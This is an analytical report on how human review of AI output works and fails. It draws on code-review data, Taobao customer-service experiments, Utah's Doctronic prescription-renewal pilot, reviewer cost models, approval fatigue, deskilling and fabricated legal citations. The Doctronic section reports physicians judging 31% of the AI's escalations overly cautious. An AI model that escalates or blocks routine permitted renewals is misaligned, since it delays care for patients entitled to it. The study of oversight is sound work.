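| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

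Almost a third of the changes therefore received no human review, so a company that began with programmers assisted by AI was close to running an autonomous product for part of its code. Reviewers who approve a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

Reverts stayed flat as human review declined, so human review may have added little protection against the faults that lead to reverts. But AI reviewers took over some of the checking, the models improved during the study, and the company may have let its safer changes through without human review. The data can't separate these explanations, and the study had no second company that kept its human reviewers for comparison.

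Other organisations show part of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use than for others. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on the AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on the others, so reviewers were writing less about all code. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers may turn to AI reviewers because they have too many pull requests to read.

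### Customer service with the AI in two different roles

Two randomised experiments at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, tested AI first as an assistant to human agents and then in their place. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which took place in early 2024 and involved 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year's experience. About half gained access to an AI that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a reply, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Access shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no measurable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, which is the better sign of whether the agent had solved it.

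Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so the effect of using them was larger than the average across all chats, but again only on speed and ratings. Despite the average gain, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose among the fifth of agents with the best ratings beforehand. These agents spent longer away in other chats when they used the AI, which may have interrupted the conversation.

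In August 2024, the AI began to answer some customers itself, with a human on the loop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared 302 workers who supervised it with 345 who handled every chat themselves. The AI took only standard requests, less than 10% of the total. A worker could take over at any time, and a monitoring program escalated chats that seemed to be going wrong. Chats assigned to the AI were 16.8% shorter than similar ones handled by people, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts within seven days did not change significantly.

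Outcomes after a handover depended on the reason for it. Wang and colleagues matched each of the AI's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program escalated a technical problem | 44% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program escalated an upset customer | 9% | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
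| Worker chose to step in | 12% | Down 3 points (uncertain) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers could rescue a chat when the AI reached the limits of its ability, though these chats took 19% longer than if a person had handled them throughout. Workers did much worse, and sent fewer messages, when the program called them in to deal with an upset customer, usually late in the conversation. Earlier intervention may have helped, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall fall in ratings. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, because workers chose which chats to enter and the program flagged customers who were already unhappy.

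The clearest benefit was that workers who supervised the AI received ratings 0.09 points higher from customers they served without it, apparently because they had more attention to give those customers. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in quality.

Customer-service AI has improved since 2024. In an eight-day randomised test reported in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a newer agent handled 80.8% of cases without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's existing bot. The rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours was 28.9% for the newer agent and 34.1% for the existing bot. Among the interactions experts reviewed, they found errors in 9.3% of the newer agent's and 25.9% of the existing bot's. The test compared two automated systems, so it doesn't show how either compares with human staff.

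## How reliable are products that act without a reviewer?

There is little good evidence on how reliable language-model products are when nobody reviews their output. One reason is that products described as autonomous often have reviewers. When Utah let an AI from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI had gained clinical authority "without human oversight" for the first time in the United States. Seven months later, physicians were still checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

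The Utah pilot is still worth studying closely because it is designed to remove those physicians in stages and the state has published much of the paperwork. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive some state rules for companies testing AI.

### From the patient's request to the pharmacy

Doctronic's service covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

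The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets out how an AI renews a prescription. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The AI reads the photograph and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, whether she has had any blood tests she needs, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

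Some reasons for escalating a case to a physician are fixed in advance. They include a newer prescription in the database with a different dose, conflicting answers from the patient, a case outside the guidelines and a possible complication. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it back to one.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
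|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later cases | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Doctronic becomes an autonomous product in phase two, when renewals take effect before a physician sees them. A pharmacist still dispenses the drug, so the patient doesn't depend on software alone.

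Reports differ on how many cases physicians will review in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a review of all 1,000 cases in that phase and leaves sampling to phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) also puts full review before sampling, so the 10% figure probably belongs to phase three.

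The threshold for leaving phase one also seems to have become stricter. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients. By April 2026, Deseret News (2026) was reporting that the system had to complete at least 250 renewals in each of the nine drug classes, or 2,250 in total.

By August 2026, no drug class had run without prior review. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were reviewing every order and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. About a month later, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". By the end of September the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals, so at most two classes could have reached 250. Any later move to phase two can therefore have involved only a small part of the service.

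### What the reviewing physicians found

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The figures below apply the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and by TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to 1,000 cases.

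| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only a second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician found this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

Some reports say that physicians agreed with the AI 91% of the time and others say 97%, because the higher figure includes a second physician's opinion. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The 91% is the better measure of how often a reviewer agrees with the AI, because the second physician apparently didn't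 look at renewals that the first had approved, so a second opinion could only raise the figure.

If the second physician was always right, the first delayed 43 sound renewals to stop 22 doubtful ones. That tradeoff might be worthwhile, since a delay usually does less harm than the wrong drug. But the second physician may also have been wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a good sign for the AI, but it also means physicians' agreement is an imprecise measure of its errors.

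The physicians based their judgements on what the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a new symptom and the AI didn't ask, the AI and the physician could both wrongly approve the renewal because neither knew about it. Reviewers also tend to accept recommendations they have already seen, so the 91% may be too high.

In October, the public radio station KUER published data for a longer period, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. This seems to conflict with the 72% in the earlier data, but that percentage may cover only requests that reached a clinical decision. Some people probably gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. Those failures are not medical errors, but they matter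 because convenience is the service's main selling point.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI because of a safety concern. If the AI had completed all 13, they made up more than 2% of the fewer than 600 renewals it completed, which is close to the 3% in the May data. Without prior review, such renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, the monthly sample would include only about 5% to 10% of them, after the patients had received their drugs.

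How much harm they would do is uncertain. Doctronic rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to an update about three months into the pilot in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company has also reported no adverse events. However, physicians authorised those renewals first, so these results describe the product under supervision.

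The record is also short. Even if 600 renewals caused no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200 (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For a drug class that had just completed 250 renewals without harm, it could be as high as one in 83. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such case in the first 250 renewals and a 29% chance in the first 1,250.

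Doctronic's earlier evidence is less relevant to renewals. In a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed the state. Both founders co-authored the study. Urgent care also rarely raises the main question in a renewal, which is whether a drug that suited the patient a year ago still does.

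### The medical board's call to stop

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued in their letter that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years. At a March meeting, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

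The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. This was a reasonable answer to fears about patients in phase one, but it did little to justify phases two and three, when physicians would no longer review every decision. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the current review in its own letter but objected to the plan to let renewals proceed without it.

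The most specific medical objection is that the AI may lack information it needs. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it may not show that her kidneys are failing or that her blood pressure is now too low. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials showing that the AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The AI can ask the patient about her test results, but she may not know them. A critic pointed out in *Drug Topics* (2026) that a pharmacist can take her blood pressure before renewing a drug such as lisinopril, but the AI cannot.

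In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted part of this criticism. It acknowledged that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, but decided not to require access to it. Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, but those who declined both could still get a renewal.

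Their main argument was that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. A physician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. This is a fair reason not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But according to the memo, pharmacists also talk with the patient, and sometimes know her, which the AI can't reproduce.

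Officials also argued that the service excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose depends on blood tests. The memo itself proposed requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. According to the state's later slides, one drug had come off the list.

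The case for continuing is largely about access to care. An estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memo cites estimates that failure to take medication as prescribed contributes to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. Easier renewals could therefore be valuable, but these figures don't measure how many missed doses this service prevents. In its three-month update, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A $4 renewal is cheaper than Doctronic's $39 video visit, but the visit may reveal problems that a renewal misses.

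Another defence is that the AI errs on the side of caution. Physicians considered 31% of its escalations unnecessary, and the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. But Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the phase one results will no longer describe the system patients use.

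Better evidence may come from outside the company. In April, Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that flaws in the data collection could leave the state with poor data and harmed patients. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which Nonalgorithmic describes as a review by ten volunteer clinicians.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A patient harmed by a wrong renewal can still sue, because the agreement preserves everyone's legal remedies. The state waives only certain enforcement of licensing and telehealth rules, and the waiver also covers physicians who serve as the named prescriber for the AI's renewals without dealing with the patient.

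Doctronic's terms of service, however, limited its liability. In the version the office reviewed in May 2026, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," denied that there was a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list changes to the terms that clarify liability. It is unclear how far those changes went, because Nonalgorithmic was still reporting in November that the terms cap damages and require individual arbitration.

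Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Insurance makes a successful claimant more likely to be paid, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, said that courts had not resolved that question, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

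After an ordinary prescription renewal, the patient can complain about a named clinician who has a licence and an insurer. A paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* describes a longer chain of responsibility for an automated renewal, which includes the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. At least one physician approves each renewal in phase one, but there may be no such approval in later phases. The patient may also find it harder to prove what happened, because the agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must, however, log the AI's decisions for review.

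### Customer service without a person

Customer-service errors usually do less harm than medication errors, so companies have been quicker to let language models serve customers alone. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and problems took less than two minutes to resolve instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

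Klarna's retreat was smaller than it sounds. The company kept the assistant, and people had handled a third of the chats even in the first month. The episode is a warning against relying on speed and satisfaction scores. All the figures came from Klarna, and none of them shows how often the AI was wrong.

The Taobao experiment from August 2024 comes closer to comparing AI with people. When no worker stepped in, customers made repeat contact about as often as after similar chats handled by people, but they gave much lower ratings. The AI may therefore have solved problems about as often while giving customers a worse experience.

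Newer agents finish more cases, but a finished case isn't always resolved. In the eight-day test of a newer agent, the agent finished most cases without an operator, but more than a quarter of customers came back within two days. A company that advertises only the share of finished cases counts a customer who gives up as a success. The company may also have to pay for the agent's errors, as Air Canada did.

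Driverless taxis are the best-measured autonomous service, although they are not language-model products. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, compared its cars' record over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. The researchers had an interest in the result, but outsiders can check crashes against police reports and insurance claims, and a bad answer in a chat rarely leaves such records. Waymo's cars also get some human help, since remote staff give advice when the software can't tell how to proceed, but the software keeps control of the driving.

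### Easier cases make autonomous products look better

The comparison with human drivers is informative because the researchers tried to use similar roads for both. Companies usually give autonomous products the easier cases, as Taobao did with standard requests, so error rates can be misleading when the cases aren't matched.

In Utah, the selection happens in three steps. The state and the company first excluded controlled substances, injectable drugs and other medicines they considered risky. Patients then decide whether to use the service, and the office acknowledges in its memo that nobody knows how those who do differ from those who don't. Finally, the AI passes more than a quarter of the remaining cases to physicians. The renewals it approves itself should therefore be safer than average, whether an AI or a physician handles them.

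An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an autonomous service handles 900 simple renewals and 100 complicated ones, with error rates of 2% and 12%, and so makes 30 errors. A supervised service handles 300 simple renewals and 700 complicated ones, with error rates of 1% and 8%, and makes 59 errors. The autonomous service appears about twice as reliable, even though the supervised one is better at both kinds of renewal. A fair test would randomly assign similar requests to the two services and follow the patients afterwards.

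A low error rate on easy cases is also weak evidence of reliability on harder ones. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah has already gone beyond renewals by authorising an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

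Giving an AI the simple cases also makes the people who handle the rest look less reliable. If a clinic's doctors make errors on 1% of simple renewals and 8% of complicated ones, and half of the renewals are simple, their overall error rate is 4.5%. Once the AI takes over the simple renewals, the doctors' error rate rises to 8%, even though they are no less careful than before.

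## Why does human review break down in commercial use?

Companies usually buy AI drafting tools to save labour, but careful checking takes labour too. Suppose a nurse needs 10 minutes to write a reply to a patient. If the AI writes a draft, she needs 2 minutes to skim it for anything odd, or 8 minutes to check each statement against the patient's record. With these invented figures, skimming saves 8 minutes per reply, while checking every statement saves 2.

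| How the nurse works | Minutes per message | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Writes every reply herself | 10 | – |
| Skims every draft | 2 | 80% |
| Verifies one draft in three and skims the rest | 4 | 60% |
| Verifies every draft | 8 | 20% |
| Verifies every draft and spends 5 minutes repairing one in five | 9 | 10% |

A vendor could truthfully tell the clinic that drafts save 80% of the nurse's time and that she looks at every one, but she saves that much only if she skims them. If two in five drafts need a five-minute repair, she saves no time when she verifies them all.

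The staffing plan therefore limits how careful the review can be. If the clinic schedules 4 minutes per message, the nurse can verify at most a third of the drafts, even if clinic policy requires checking them all.

### What checking costs in practice

Review time limits the savings even when the AI is nearly instant. The tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic office work, took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand, while reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced its attempts in about 4.5 minutes. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that an expert who reviews everything can therefore work at most 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement said "roughly 100x faster", which counts only the model's time. The GDPval paper estimates a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times when experts redo the work that fails. A better model would fail less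 often, but the speedup could not exceed about 3.7 times unless reviewing became quicker.

Messages to patients are shorter, but the problem is similar. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI-written replies with those the clinicians wrote. The AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions or contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested changing her diet, and the physician replaced it with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

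According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply than they would writing their own. This is an inference from how much the texts differ, as the researchers have not yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors had to change less than 30% of it. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In an early-2025 study by the evaluator METR, programmers took 19% longer with AI, and Lijo notes that they misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

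Computer logs give a firmer but still modest figure. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI drafts. Replies went out 6.76% sooner, but staff needed slightly more steps to send them. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

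Time spent reading unused drafts can cancel the time saved by the used ones. If the nurse in the example skims 100 drafts, uses 20 and writes the other 80 replies herself, she spends 1,000 minutes, the same as without the AI. Real staff can probably dismiss a bad draft in seconds, which may be why the New York system still had a small gain.

Physicians may save no time or effort by using AI drafts if they check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 24 reports written by a small language model, Qwen3-8B. The screen showed each section beside charts of the patient's data to make checking easy. The physicians changed only about 8% of the text and found no dangerous errors, but they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no difference from writing by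 hand. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox": however good the drafts were, the physicians felt they had to verify everything because they remained responsible for it. This evidence is weak because it relies on the ratings of three people, and the study did not measure how long they took.

These physicians behaved very differently from those in Biro's experiment, many of whom sent faulty drafts unedited. A clinic that measured only speed would prefer the physicians in Biro's experiment, because sending a draft unedited is faster than correcting it.

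In an experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Over 100 such tasks, using GPT-4 would save 1,150 minutes and add 24.5 wrong answers, or one for every 47 minutes saved. Lijo calculates that it was worth using only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

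### When the reviewer doesn't pay for the mistake

Even a reviewer who weighs costs sensibly may check too little if somebody else bears most of the cost of an error. Lijo's model of checking shows how. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If a share q of drafts is faulty, a missed error costs c minutes and a repair takes R minutes, the checking time that minimises total cost is

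V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves, so the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes and missing it wastes ten hours, so q† is about 0.85%. The table below applies the formula to his example and then to a reviewer who loses only one of the ten hours because a customer or another department loses the rest.

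| Faulty drafts | Checking time if the reviewer bears all ten hours | Errors that get through | Checking time if the reviewer bears one hour | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% | 3.5 minutes | 10% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 0 minutes | 10% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 0 minutes | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% |

When 10% of drafts are faulty, the second reviewer checks none of them and lets through about twelve times as many errors as the first. This isn't lazy or careless by her own reckoning, which counts only a tenth of the damage. A bonus for speed would give her even more reason not to check.

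In the model, better AI also doesn't necessarily make supervised work more reliable. For the first reviewer, the share of errors that get through stays at 0.85% as the AI improves from 20% faulty drafts to 2%, because she spends less time checking. Quality rises only once the AI is good enough that she stops checking. This result depends on simplified assumptions, including at most one important error per draft, and no one has tested it on people.

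Overestimating the AI's accuracy has a similar effect. In the ten-hour example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of her own time per draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes, if at least 8.5% of drafts are faulty. Lijo tested this by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told the model that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40. When he told it the true rate, it missed none. Also telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. People may react less strongly to a stated error rate, but they also often learn how accurate a product is from the company that sells it.

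A company has to check many drafts before it can know that checks are unnecessary. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, it would have to check about 350 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Where checking is cheap, much of this conflict disappears, as it did for the law students whose assistant cited passages from the case file.

### Too many cases for each reviewer

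The best-known example of overloaded reviewers predates the use of language models in business. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare each claim's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures. When the two didn't match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

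At that pace, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. According to the report, the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, but a patient could still end up with the bill.

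Cigna's software applied simple rules, but language models make the same overload easier to create because they increase the volume of work without adding reviewers. At the software company He and colleagues studied, each human reviewer had about 50% more code changes to read, even though people had stopped reviewing many of the company's changes.

### Repeated approvals

Unlike overload, approval fatigue can affect reviewers who have enough time for each case. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who have to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* summarises the interview.

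Brandwine compares this to a nurse who runs to every alarm on her first day. Most alarms are false, so after some weeks she responds more slowly, nothing bad happens, and the slower response becomes normal. Sociologists call this process the normalisation of deviance. It is encouraged by the rarity of errors. If one agent action in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves 50 in a row without looking has a 78% chance of approving nothing harmful. When that happens, her experience suggests that looking is a waste of time.

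Brandwine's claim is a security engineer's judgement, not a measurement, and his employer, Amazon, benefits from it. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, and that customers can run many more agents if no one has to approve each step. Brandwine would replace those approvals with automatic limits on what agents may do and hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for the results.

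Amazon still uses human review elsewhere. In June 2025, its security chief, Steve Schmidt, said a person was still critical for validating actions before deployment, though low-risk systems could have more autonomy (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents involving AI-assisted code. The two positions are compatible because a senior engineer who reads one important change has a different job from someone who clicks "allow" every few seconds.

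### Reviewers who can't know or can't refuse

Human review can fail when the person lacks information, as in one of the Amazon incidents. Amazon said the cause was an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki," not faulty AI-written code. The engineer stood between the AI's advice and the live system, as a human in the loop is supposed to. Reading the advice more carefully would have helped only if something in it had shown that the source was out of date.

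Other reviewers have the information to spot a mistake but not the authority to correct it. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported on NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth that used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in rehabilitation. Managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay, and staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But if the target worked as STAT described, an employee who could see that a patient wasn't ready to go home had a strong reason to keep quiet. The algorithm was an older predictive system, not a language model.

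Less drastic pressures probably matter more often. A nurse can accept a draft with one click, but if she rejects it, she has to write the reply herself. If her manager also tracks how many drafts she uses, which vendors' dashboards make easy, she has another reason to accept.

### Losing the skill that review depends on

Reviewers need to be able to do a task to recognise when the AI has done it badly, but they get less practice once the AI does it for them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before and after its introduction.

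Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. Critics pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

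Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to build, so the doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the software to highlight something. A changed habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Either would worry a company that relies on its staff to take over when the AI fails. It isn't known whether the same thing happens to people who review text. A nurse who hasn't written a reply from scratch for a year might forget which questions to ask, or might stay in practice by asking them on the telephone every day.

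### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings provide the largest public record of professionals who signed off on AI errors. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and reference numbers, and some lawyers have submitted them to judges as real. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database held 2,334 from around the world by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

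In most of the American cases, people were representing themselves, so no professional review had failed. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

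These lawyers mostly worked alone or in small offices. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025, involving 129 firms and public offices. Half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Small firms are also the most common kind, so this doesn't prove they are worse at checking. But Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, illness, family duties and a lack of support staff, which make an AI draft more appealing and leave less time to verify it.

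Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised legal tools. Most entries don't record which product a lawyer used. Of the 117 that do, about half involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 that involve tools sold to lawyers. Some of those tools search a legal library before they answer, but they still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries in research cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though the tools tested date from 2024.

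The time verification takes explains only part of this. A lawyer can find out whether a cited case exists in less than a minute by searching for its name in a legal research service. Reading the decision to see whether it supports the argument takes far longer. Many of the lawyers in the database apparently skipped even the search. Some may have trusted the tool, and others may have assumed that a colleague had checked.

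### How courts have responded

Judges often only warn the offender, as the sample of entries on Charlotin's page shows. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 list a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. The amounts include fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The largest is $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court found that the lawyers had tried to cover up the problem by deleting the invented cases and leaving the legal claims in place.

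Dishonesty afterwards tends to make the penalty worse. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

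Fines for people without lawyers are rarer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 in the United States by March 2026. Charlotin told the publication that hallucinations were often only one of several reasons for a fine, because many of these people also brought abusive lawsuits.

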